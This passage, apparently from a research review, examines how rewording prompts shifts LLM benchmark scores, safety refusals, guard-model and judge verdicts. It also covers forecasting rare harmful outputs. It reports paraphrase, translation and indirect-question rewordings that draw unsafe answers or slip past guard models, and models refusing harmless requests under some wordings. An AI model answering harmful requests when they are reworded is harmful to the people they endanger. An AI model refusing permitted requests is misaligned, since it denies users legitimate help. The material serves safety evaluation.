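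The figures are an upper bound on the effect of wording, because each prompt ran only once. Suppose the right answer to a question has an elicitation probability of 0.5 under every wording. Ten wordings with one run each will produce about five right answers and five wrong ones, so the model will seem sensitive to wording even though wording has no effect. Separating the two causes requires several runs of each prompt. The total variance can then be divided into differences between items, between wordings of the same item, and between runs of the same wording. With only one run per prompt, Romanou and colleagues had to count differences between runs as differences between wordings.

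The third part can be large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. Romanou and colleagues reduced this noise by using settings that make answers nearly repeatable, such as a temperature of zero for Claude.

How much noise remains depends on the model. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) gave the same prompts to three newer models ten times each, at a temperature of 0.2. It scored agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on two survey questions, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. With a model like GPT-5.4-mini, running each wording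 only once could greatly exaggerate the effect of rewording.

The within-item share also depends on which changes the tester includes. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that harsher changes would automatically raise it. Their set includes heavy typos and rows of quotation marks, so ordinary rephrasing alone would probably give a lower share.

### What an extra wording is worth

The same split shows how much a tester gains by asking each question several times in different words. Suppose there are N items with K wordings each, a fraction w of the total variance σ² is within items, and the tester draws the wordings separately for each item. The variance of the average score is then

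σ² × [(1 − w)/N + w/(NK)]

An average over n independent tests has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent tests that the whole set is worth:

n = N / (1 − w + w/K)

A benchmark of 100 items in five wordings each yields 500 answers. If a quarter of the variance in scores is within items, the variance of the mean score is the total variance multiplied by 0.75/100 + 0.25/500 = 0.008, or 1/125. The 500 answers therefore estimate the mean only as precisely as 125 independent tests would.

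| Share of variance within items | Worth of 100 items in 5 wordings | Worth with unlimited wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every item homogeneous) | 100 tests | 100 tests |
| 1/4 | 125 tests | 133 tests |
| 1/2 | 167 tests | 200 tests |
| 1 (no difference between items) | 500 tests | no limit |

The more uniform the classes are, the less each extra wording adds. If every item is homogeneous, the other 400 answers only repeat what the first 100 showed. Suppose all 500 answers are right. A tester who treats them as independent would calculate a zero-failure bound of 0.6% on the failure rate at 95% confidence. But if the items are homogeneous, there were only 100 independent tests, and the bound is about 3%.

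Testers often use the same five templates for every item. If a template lowers the score on all items, adding more items can't average out the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) includes a separate term for this error, which shrinks only as the number of templates grows. Suppose these shared effects make up 1% of the total variance in the example, and other within-item differences make up 24%. The bracket becomes 0.75/100 + 0.24/500 + 0.01/5, or about 0.01, so the 500 answers are again worth only about 100 tests. For a model with 80% accuracy, that 1% corresponds to a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between the templates' average scores.

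### Is prompt sensitivity an artifact of scoring?

A score can also change because the scoring method fails to recognise a right answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this accounts for much of the sensitivity earlier studies reported. Some studies compared the probabilities a model assigned to the options, without looking at what it would write. Others looked for an answer in a fixed form. One common method counts matching words, so a model that answers "Fifty years" when the answer key has "50 years" gets half marks.

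Hua and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each question appeared in 12 templates, which changed the instructions and layout but not the question. The researchers scored the answers with the usual rigid methods where these existed. They also used an LLM judge, a language model that received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and checked whether the response matched the correct answer.

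On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across the 12 templates was 28 percentage points under rigid scoring and about 0.5 points with the judge. With the judge, the average correlation between the rankings of four open-weight models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

Hua and colleagues also checked several other explanations. A second judge from a different company gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge, and human annotators agreed closely with the judge overall. On the MATH benchmark, where the rigid method can recognise equivalent mathematical expressions, scores were already stable without a judge. The judge also reduced the standard deviation for Llama 2, an older model, from 14 points to 1.8, so better models do not explain the result. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges can be sensitive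 to their own prompts when choosing between two responses, but comparing a response with a known answer leaves less room for opinion.

Messing's results show that one scoring problem can dominate a study. On MMLU, the accuracy of three models averaged between 83.9% and 85.3% across four templates, and the templates accounted for only 2.7% of the variance of the overall average. A fifth template did not tell the models to answer with a letter, and the test cut off many of their replies before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this template, but including it and counting the cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the templates' share of the variance to 70%. These shares are not comparable with the percentages from Brittlebench, because they describe the variance of an average over many questions, where differences on single questions largely cancel out.

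Hua and colleagues' objection probably applies to some of the Brittlebench figures. Romanou and colleagues required the models to put the chosen letter inside a special tag, and their software read only what was in the tag. When they added quotation marks as padding to prompts that included solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7%. Guessing would score about 20 to 25%, so the model probably often failed to give an answer the software could read.

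Claude Opus 4.5's results also hint that rigid scoring accounts for part of the drop. In the main results, typos, missing function words and extra spaces lowered its score by 5.1 points on average. The analysis of step-by-step reasoning left out questions whose answers the software could not extract, and there the same three changes lowered its score by only 2.8 points when it answered without reasoning. The two analyses may weight the benchmarks differently, so rigid scoring may not explain the whole difference.

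Whether an unreadable answer counts as a failure depends on how the answer is used. A student who sees the right option without the tag has lost nothing, but a program that needs the tag to read the answer will break. Rigid scoring therefore measures a real failure when the answers are meant for such a program.

### Stable averages and unstable questions

Better scoring does not remove all the instability. For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues asked people to label one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They used Gemma 2 for three benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini for the other three. The model was either right under every template or wrong under every template on only 73% of the questions.

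| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same result in all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma 2 | 52% |

In these figures, 27% of the questions formed mixed classes, even though the templates left the question itself unchanged and people did the scoring. Hua and colleagues, however, read the figures as further evidence of stability.

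Both findings can be true because changes on individual questions cancel out in the average. Gemma 2 gave mixed results on 14% of the ARC-Challenge questions. Suppose a model is unstable on 140 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and has an independent 50% chance of getting each of those right under any given template. The number it gets right among the 140 has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25), or about 5.9, so accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points across templates. That is close to the 0.5 points that Hua and colleagues measured. A standard deviation this small is therefore weak evidence that one wording can stand for another on a particular question.

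The 73% may be somewhat too low, because a single wrong label among 12 can make a homogeneous question look mixed. If 1% of the labels were wrong, independently of one another, about 11% of perfectly homogeneous questions would appear mixed. Errors are more likely on NarrativeQA and SimpleQA, where the annotators agreed less often than on the other benchmarks. The 73% could also be too high, because 12 templates are a small part of the class and trying more could only increase the number of mixed questions.

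Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern when they paraphrased the questions themselves. They tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, with settings meant to give the same answer each time. Average accuracy over the paraphrases was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording, and always within 7.3. For each question, they then compared a model's result on the original wording with its most common result over all wordings. For the smallest models, the two differed on up to 23% of questions. In one case, 23% differed although overall accuracy was exactly the same.

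The strongest model tested, GPT-4.1 from 2025, was steadier but still inconsistent. On SimpleQA, 30% of the questions received different verdicts for different wordings, though some of these changes were only between a wrong answer and no answer, which were scored separately. The figure was 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems scored only as right or wrong, and 8% on the harder MATH-500. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent than smaller ones, and reasoning before answering also improved consistency.

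Some of the apparent instability on GSM8K could come from faulty paraphrases. Models as different as GPT-4.1 and Qwen 2.5 7B all lost between 4 and 7 points on the benchmark on average, as one would expect if a few paraphrases had dropped a necessary detail. However, Faghih and colleagues report that their conclusions held when several judges checked the paraphrases more strictly.

Choosing a better template would not solve the problem. In tests of four models, Sadrieh found that a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all examples. On average, 54% of the variation in results on individual examples came from the interaction between template and example, so a template that helped on one question hurt on another.

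### Medical questions

The consequences of a changed answer depend on the question. In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) gives an example in which reordering a patient's description changed a model's diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting lung condition) to pulmonary oedema (a build-up of fluid in the lungs). Alkaeed concludes that medical language models are not inherently safe and that minor changes in phrasing can produce harmful advice.

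Its measured effects are milder than this suggests. For each kind of change, Alkaeed tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 questions from a medical exam benchmark. All five models belong to older generations. The main measures were the share of valid responses and how closely the text of a response resembled the reference answer. For GPT-3.5, the share of valid responses fell from 99.2% to 96.1% when Alkaeed replaced medical terms with synonyms, and to 94.2% when the sentence structure changed. The similarity score fell from 92.1 to 89.1 and 87.2 respectively. The other four models showed similar small declines.

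These measures are a poor guide to medical safety. As Alkaeed acknowledges, similarity scores can miss a negation or the stage of a disease, so a dangerous answer may score well. A correct answer in different words may also score badly. Rewording may also have changed the meaning of some questions. For example, the study treats "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which means listening to the sounds of the body. The study shows that rewording can change some older models' medical answers, but it does not give a reliable rate of harmful changes.

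*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) asked each model 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu, 30 times each in identical words. Each model's answers were closely similar, with an average similarity of 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.97 for Gemini 3 Flash on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores don't measure whether the answers were right, or whether they would stay similar if a doctor or patient phrased the question differently.

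### Newer models

The newest models with detailed rewording results, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in 2025. How models released in the second half of 2026 respond to rewording is still unknown. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) includes more recent models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, but it tests them by adding misleading arguments and pressure from supposed authorities. These additions change the content of the prompt, so a model that changes its answer has not necessarily treated two equivalent questions differently.

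Larger and newer models were less affected by rewording in some of these experiments but not in others, so past trends are not a reliable guide to how newer models will behave. Newer models also tend to score close to 100% on old benchmarks, which leaves little room for average accuracy to vary. A fair test would need questions that the models sometimes get wrong, several runs of each wording, and scoring that recognises right answers in any form.

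## Experiments that reword harmful and harmless requests

A model's average accuracy across wordings is the right measure for many purposes, but not for safety tests, because a person who wants help with something harmful needs only one wording that works.

Suppose a tester puts 100 harmful requests to two models, each request in five wordings. The first model complies with 5 requests in every wording and refuses the other 95. The second complies with 25 requests, each in only one wording. Both models comply with 25 of the 500 prompts, or 5%. If users ask once, in a wording picked at random, the two models are equally risky. But a user who keeps rewording requests can get help with five times as many of them from the second model.

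A model fails on a harmless request by refusing it. One wording that triggers a refusal usually does less harm than one that gets a harmful request answered, because the user can rephrase, though some will give up.

Testers have long known that wording might matter, but testing many wordings is expensive. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) included 20 linguistic variations of each of its 440 unsafe requests. Its developers ran the original requests on 56 models but ran the variations on only some of those models, to save computing costs.

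### 370 requests in five forms

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, measured what a tester misses by using only the canonical prompt. Their 370 harmful requests came from two public benchmarks and covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violence. Each request had five forms: the canonical English prompt, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question.

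Some earlier studies asked the tested model to do the rewording itself, so their results depended on its skill at rewording as well as its safety. Zhou and colleagues instead wrote every form in advance and sent identical text to all five models at temperature 0.

The LLM judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose developer had no model in the test. It judged whether the model had refused each request and whether each response contained harmful content that someone could use. One person labelled 185 responses without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement on unsafe content was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.92 for English responses, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for mixed ones.

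The same judge checked whether each rewording kept the intent of the original. It approved 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which were more abstract than the original request.

The table shows the share of the 370 requests that drew an unsafe response. The last column gives the share that drew a safe response in the canonical prompt but an unsafe one in at least one other form.

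| Model | Canonical prompt | Worst single form | At least one of five forms | Newly unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 6.2% |

### Stable averages, unstable requests

Averaged over the five models, the canonical prompts drew unsafe responses 12.4% of the time, the Chinese translations 12.5%, and the other forms between 7.9% and 11.1%. No form was the worst for every model. Zhou and colleagues compared each rewording with the canonical prompt on each model, for a total of 20 comparisons. Six showed a significant difference, and in five of those the rewording made the model safer. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with Chinese translations, where 24 responses became unsafe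 and 2 became safe. In most comparisons, few responses changed between safe and unsafe, so the comparisons could easily have missed moderate effects.

Yet between 5.4% and 13.0% of requests (20 to 48 of the 370) were safe in the canonical prompt but unsafe in at least one other form. The gap is clearest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handled 48 requests safely in the canonical prompt but unsafely in at least one of the four rewordings. Each rewording still had a lower overall unsafe rate than the canonical prompt, so a tester comparing averages would conclude that rewording made the model safer.

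Zhou and colleagues call the canonical prompt an optimistic estimator, and it does underestimate the share of requests that fail in at least one form. However, it slightly overestimates the failure rate of a form drawn at random from the five: the canonical prompt failed 12.4% of the time, against 10.9% for a random form. Neither measure shows what someone could find by searching, because the researchers chose the forms beforehand rather than adapting them to the models' responses.

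Testing a single form, picked at random, revealed on average 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five. Three forms revealed 85% and four revealed 93%. Zhou and colleagues suggest testing roughly three forms, but five forms reach 100% only because they tested no others. The fifth form added the last 7%, so a sixth would probably have revealed more failures.

Changes in meaning explain little of the result. When the researchers left out rewordings that had failed the intent check, the share of requests that failed in at least one form fell from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and did not change for GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3. The lack of variety among the rewordings is a bigger limitation. Three of the four relied on the same translation software, and the only languages were English and Chinese. The indirect questions, which did not use that software, by themselves made 1.1% to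 4.6% of requests newly unsafe in the three models for which Zhou and colleagues give a figure. The researchers also cut responses off at 256 tokens, so they may have missed harmful content that would have come later. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Repeating the same wording

A model can also change its answer by chance. To measure how often this happens, Zhou and colleagues sent the canonical prompts to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times each at temperature 0. DeepSeek-V3 worded 98% of its repeated answers differently, but none of the 370 requests went from safe to unsafe with either model. At 95% confidence, chance therefore affects at most about 1% of requests, compared with 9.2% and 6.2% for rewording. The researchers did not run this check on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model for which rewording had the largest effect.

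Other models are less consistent. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts, without rewording them, to four small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Over five runs at temperature 0, the verdict changed at least once for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%.

These figures are not directly comparable with Zhou and colleagues' zero. Larsen used three labels (refusal, partial help and full help) and counted changes in either direction. Some of the changes came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, and for 9 of those prompts the judge gave the identical answers mixed labels. Even so, a tester cannot assume that the zero holds for another model or another judge.

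### Refusals of harmless requests

Zhou and colleagues put 250 harmless prompts through the same procedure. These came from XSTest, a benchmark of requests that merely sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Among prompts that a model had answered in their canonical form, rewording led to new refusals of:

- 6.0% for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o
- 10.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro
- 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash
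- 18.0% for DeepSeek-V3

So rewording leads a model to refuse some requests it would otherwise answer, as well as to answer some it would otherwise refuse. However, the harmless and harmful prompts covered different topics. The repeat test also covered only the harmful prompts, so some of the new refusals may be due to chance.

The size of the effect varies a good deal with the request. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) found that small changes reversed more than 20% of refusals for some kinds of request and none for others. In *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026), models never refused to recommend a local business when the prompt asked for a list. When the prompt asked for advice or for someone to trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. It is debatable whether these prompts belong in one class, because asking for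 advice about a doctor may differ slightly from asking for a list of doctors. But a user who wants a name would probably regard them as interchangeable.

A model can refuse a similar number of requests under two wordings without refusing the same ones. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reworded an introduction in which the user claims to be a lawyer. A Llama model refused 11 of 200 requests with one version and 12 with the other, while Apertus, another model, refused 34 and 57. The Llama counts suggest that the rewording had little effect on the average refusal rate, but the two versions could have triggered refusals of entirely different requests.

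Training may be one cause of such refusals. Developers often train a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the model also learns to associate refusal with the harmless parts of those requests, such as "Can you help me". They removed the harmful parts from training requests and gave the harmless remainders to a Llama 3 model. It refused 3.6% of them before this training and 71.4% after it, although the training had included ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers. Lightly paraphrasing the remainders barely changed the refusal rate (70.6%), but rewording them more loosely lowered it to 45.4%. The looser versions also omitted some details, so wording may not explain the whole decrease. If this explanation is right, the model's own classes depend partly on which phrases happened to appear beside harmful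 ones in its training data.

### Measuring contradictory refusals

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, built a larger collection of harmless prompts, called ParaGuard, to study cases where a model accepts one wording of a request and refuses another. They started with 2,000 harmless prompts that look risky and generated five variants of each. About 10,000 prompts remained after automatic checks on meaning, wording and harmlessness.

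For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They then gave each pair a confusion score. Half of the score is the difference in perplexity, which measures how unexpected the model finds a text. Another 40% comes from differences between the vectors for the prompts' tokens, and 10% from differences in the tokens' probabilities. They report three summaries:

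- The Confusion Index is the average score over all refused prompts.
- The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with a score of at least 0.75.
- The Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the scores.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.9% | 0.029 |
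| o3 | 8.2% | 0.743 | 29.7% | 0.030 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 0.754 | 41.3% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 0.715 | 20.7% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.670 | 0.4% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 0.737 | 40.9% | 0.038 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 0.695 | 6.1% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 0.683 | 2.5% | 0.035 |

Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refuse equally often, but their Confusion Rates are 40.9% and 0.4%. Anonto and colleagues conclude that the overall refusal rate does not show how consistent the refusals are. They also found that Confusion Rates were low for refusals of the riskiest-looking prompts and high for refusals of harmless-looking prompts close to accepted ones.

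The hundredfold gap between the two models depends heavily on the cut-off. The average scores differ by only 0.067, and the cut-off of 0.75 lies just above one average and far above the other. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off of 0.70 would give rates of about 83% and 19%. The researchers chose the cut-off and the weights after trying various combinations.

The score is also an indirect measure of contradiction. It rises when a model processes two prompts differently, which could happen because the nearest accepted prompt was not very close in meaning. The check on meaning was fairly loose, and the labelling counted any response with a phrase like "sorry" or "can't" as a refusal.

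A simpler figure would be the share of the 2,000 original requests that a model accepted in some wordings and refused in others. The refusal rate does not determine this share. Mistral 7B's 499 refusals could fall on 499 different requests, making the share about a quarter, or they could cover every wording of about 90 requests, making it zero.

### Guard models and reworded answers

All these results depend on how the answers are labeled, often by another model. A guard model, for example, reads a chatbot's answer and estimates the probability that it is safe, so that an operator can block unsafe answers. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested whether six open guard models gave the same verdict when only the wording of the answer changed. In one example, a guard model scored the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" at 0.98, but scored another refusal, "I cannot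 engage in unsafe conversations", at 0.41, which is below the 0.5 needed to count as safe.

They sorted original answers by the guard model's confidence and counted how many had at least one paraphrase with the opposite verdict:

| Original score | Answers with at least one reversed verdict |
|---|---|
| Confidently safe (0.75 or above) | 0.06% to 0.8% |
| In between | 24% to 83% |
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) | 36% to 75% |

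The last row is the most worrying because rewording an unsafe answer often got it past the guard model. But figures of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% for some models suggest that few answers fell into this group. Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. One pair matches "Don't let anyone in" with "Prevent any unauthorized access", which allows authorised people in. A small language model both wrote and checked the paraphrases.

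Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guard models to be more consistent. For each set of paraphrases, they computed one target score and adjusted the model to bring every score in the set closer to it. Using the average as the target nearly eliminated reversed verdicts, but partly because it pushed scores towards "safe", and a model that calls everything safe never reverses a verdict. Accuracy on a separate benchmark fell.

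Their preferred method sets the target according to how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is near the low end, and if a few score much lower, it is near the high end. Otherwise, it is slightly below the middle. The method reduced the average rate of reversed verdicts by 45% to 81%, depending on the model. Accuracy rose by about one to three percentage points for five of the models and fell by 0.1 for the sixth. The smaller ShieldGemma model became much more consistent, with its average reversal rate falling from 35% to 6.5%, but its accuracy was still only 49%.

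The benefits carried over only partly to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk. All six models reversed confident verdicts of "unsafe" less often. Three also reversed confident verdicts of "safe" less often, but the other three reversed them more often, with the rate rising from 19% to 27% in one case.

### Judges and reworded instructions

An LLM judge's decisions also depend on how its instructions are worded. Hua and colleagues found that LLM judges remove much apparent prompt sensitivity, which makes the judges' own stability more important. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two differently worded instructions that asked for the same decision. They also repeated each instruction unchanged. The effect of rewording is the judge's agreement with itself across the two wordings minus its agreement when the wording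 stays the same.

| Task | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | −4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Judges from the same company may share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues did not count them as independent evidence. With that precaution, only the first two effects were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest change they considered important. A five-point scale also leaves more room for a judge's ratings to be inconsistent. When the researchers reduced the coherence ratings to high or low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points.

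The drop in a judge's agreement with itself when the wording changes can mislead if the judge is inconsistent even with identical wording. When asked directly for coherence ratings, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with itself 99.8% of the time with the same wording and 79.2% with different wording, a loss of 20.6 points. Inside an agent program that sent items in batches, the figures were 68.4% and 56.0%. The loss was smaller, at 12.4 points, even though the judge was much less reliable.

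This version of JudgeSense replaces one that the researchers withdrew, in which the correct option always came first and one rewording reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". Nobody has independently confirmed that the new pairs of instructions are equivalent, and none of the four tasks concerns safety.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested safety judges that compared records of AI agents' actions with a written safety policy. Three people checked that reworded policies kept the same content. For three of four small judges, rewording changed 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts beyond the changes from rerunning the same policy. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect on one judge, at 9.1%. GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, showed no extra changes.

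The judges that Weng and colleagues tested respond to what a policy requires and somewhat to its layout. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe. Weng and colleagues say that the judges react to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength, but their figures suggest a stronger reaction to real changes.

The effect on a published score can be large. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across 12 wordings of the judge's prompt. Judges seem to agree much more about refusals than about harm. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.990 between judges' scores for unnecessary refusals, but 0.356 for harmful compliance in borderline answers.

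### How judge errors create or hide differences

Let θ be the true share of unsafe answers. Let q₁ be the probability that the judge flags an unsafe answer, and q₀ the probability that it passes a safe one. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share of answers that the judge flags is

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are unsafe in both English and Chinese. For English answers, the judge flags 90% of the unsafe ones (q₁ = 0.90) and passes 98% of the safe ones (q₀ = 0.98), so it flags 10.8% of all answers. If q₀ is only 0.93 for Chinese answers, the judge flags 15.3% of them, and the model appears less safe in Chinese even though the true rates are equal. Now suppose 15% of the Chinese answers are unsafe, but the judge has q₁ = 0.60 and q₀ = 0.98 for them. It flags 10.7% of the Chinese answers, about the same as for English,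 so the results don't show the real difference.

A tester who knows q₀ and q₁ can solve the equation for θ. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₀ and q₁ from human-labelled answers. To compare wordings, the tester needs separate estimates for each one.

Errors matter even more when the tester counts requests that fail in *any* form, because each extra form is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, then with four rewordings it will mark 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8%, of safe requests as newly unsafe. That is within the range Zhou and colleagues found. A 2% error rate is plausible for their judge, since a second judge disagreed with it about unsafe content on 12 of 250 responses.

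Their repeat test is good evidence against this explanation. DeepSeek-V3 handled about 300 canonical prompts safely, and in four extra runs it worded nearly all its answers differently. Random errors at a 2% rate should have produced more than 20 false alarms in those runs, but there were none. The repeat test cannot detect errors tied to a particular form, such as a judge that misreads Chinese or mixed-language answers. The main evidence on those errors is the human check, which found fairly good agreement in every language but relied on one person's labels for 185 responses.

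## Studies that predict behaviour on untested prompts

The experiments with reworded prompts showed how often a model's behaviour changes, but only after the researchers had run every wording. A tester deciding whether to release a model needs to predict its behaviour on prompts that nobody has run. In a few studies, researchers make such predictions from a small set of prompts, then run others to check them. Some predict from how close the model came to failing on the prompts it passed. Others use ratings of what a question demands, or ask people what they expect the model to do.

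### Near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a safety test usually has hundreds or thousands of prompts, while widely used models answer billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may still occur in use. Their method gets more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour being studied, instead of recording a pass or a fail.

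A tester can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the same prompt and counting those that show the behaviour. That takes a lot of answers when the probability is small. For one exact answer, the tester can instead multiply the probabilities of its tokens, which works even if the answer's probability is one in a billion.

A passed prompt then gives information about other prompts. Myers's triangle program is right on 3841, 3841, 3841 and wrong on 3842, 3842, 3842, and the correct result gives no hint of the error. But a language model that refuses 1,000 harmful requests can have a different elicitation probability for each, and the highest ones show how fast the danger grows as users send more prompts. The method assumes that high elicitation probabilities become rarer in a regular way, and doesn't need homogeneous classes.

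### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues turn each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

As p rises from 0 to 1, ψ rises from minus infinity to plus infinity, so extending a trend in ψ can never give a probability above 1.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

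where a is a negative number. The reason comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is close to a straight line at the top. Jones and colleagues give only a loose argument for expecting that shape here, by analogy with the regular way a model's errors shrink as its training grows. The real test is whether the forecasts come true.

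They find a and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set. With 1,000 test prompts, these run from about the top 1 in 1,000 to the top 1 in 100. Now let Q be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. By definition S(Q) = 1/n, so

−log n = aQ + b, and therefore Q = −(log n + b)/a

Converting the score back gives the forecast p = exp(−exp(−Q)). (The paper's own last line has −b where this has +b, which is a slip.)

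Suppose the top 1-in-100 prompt has an elicitation probability of 0.000001 and the top 1-in-1,000 prompt has 0.0001. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5:

| Prompt | p | −log p | ψ | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | −2.63 | measured |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | 9.21 | −2.22 | measured |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 6.14 | −1.81 | forecast |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 0.017 | 4.09 | −1.41 | forecast |

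Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which divides −log p by 1.5. A tester who ran each of the 1,000 test prompts once would almost certainly see no failure, but 100,000 prompts should include one that produces a failure about once in 60 tries, a probability of 0.017. With the sign as printed in the paper, the forecast would be 0.996 instead.

The forecast depends heavily on the few points it is fitted to. If the top 1-in-1,000 prompt had a probability of 0.00003, the last row would be 0.003, and if the probability were 0.0003, the last row would be 0.06. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it, because all ten come from the same small sample.

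### How accurate the forecasts were

For the main experiment, Jones and colleagues wrote 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful then generated 100,000 prompts for each question, all meant to get another model to answer it. The researchers computed how likely each of four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models) was to give one particular harmful answer. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

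They used a simpler baseline, which assumes that all the scores follow a bell curve and calculates the expected maximum from the curve's mean and standard deviation. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

| | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, all forecasts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Average error from 100 test prompts | 2.0 | 2.4 |
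| Average error from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

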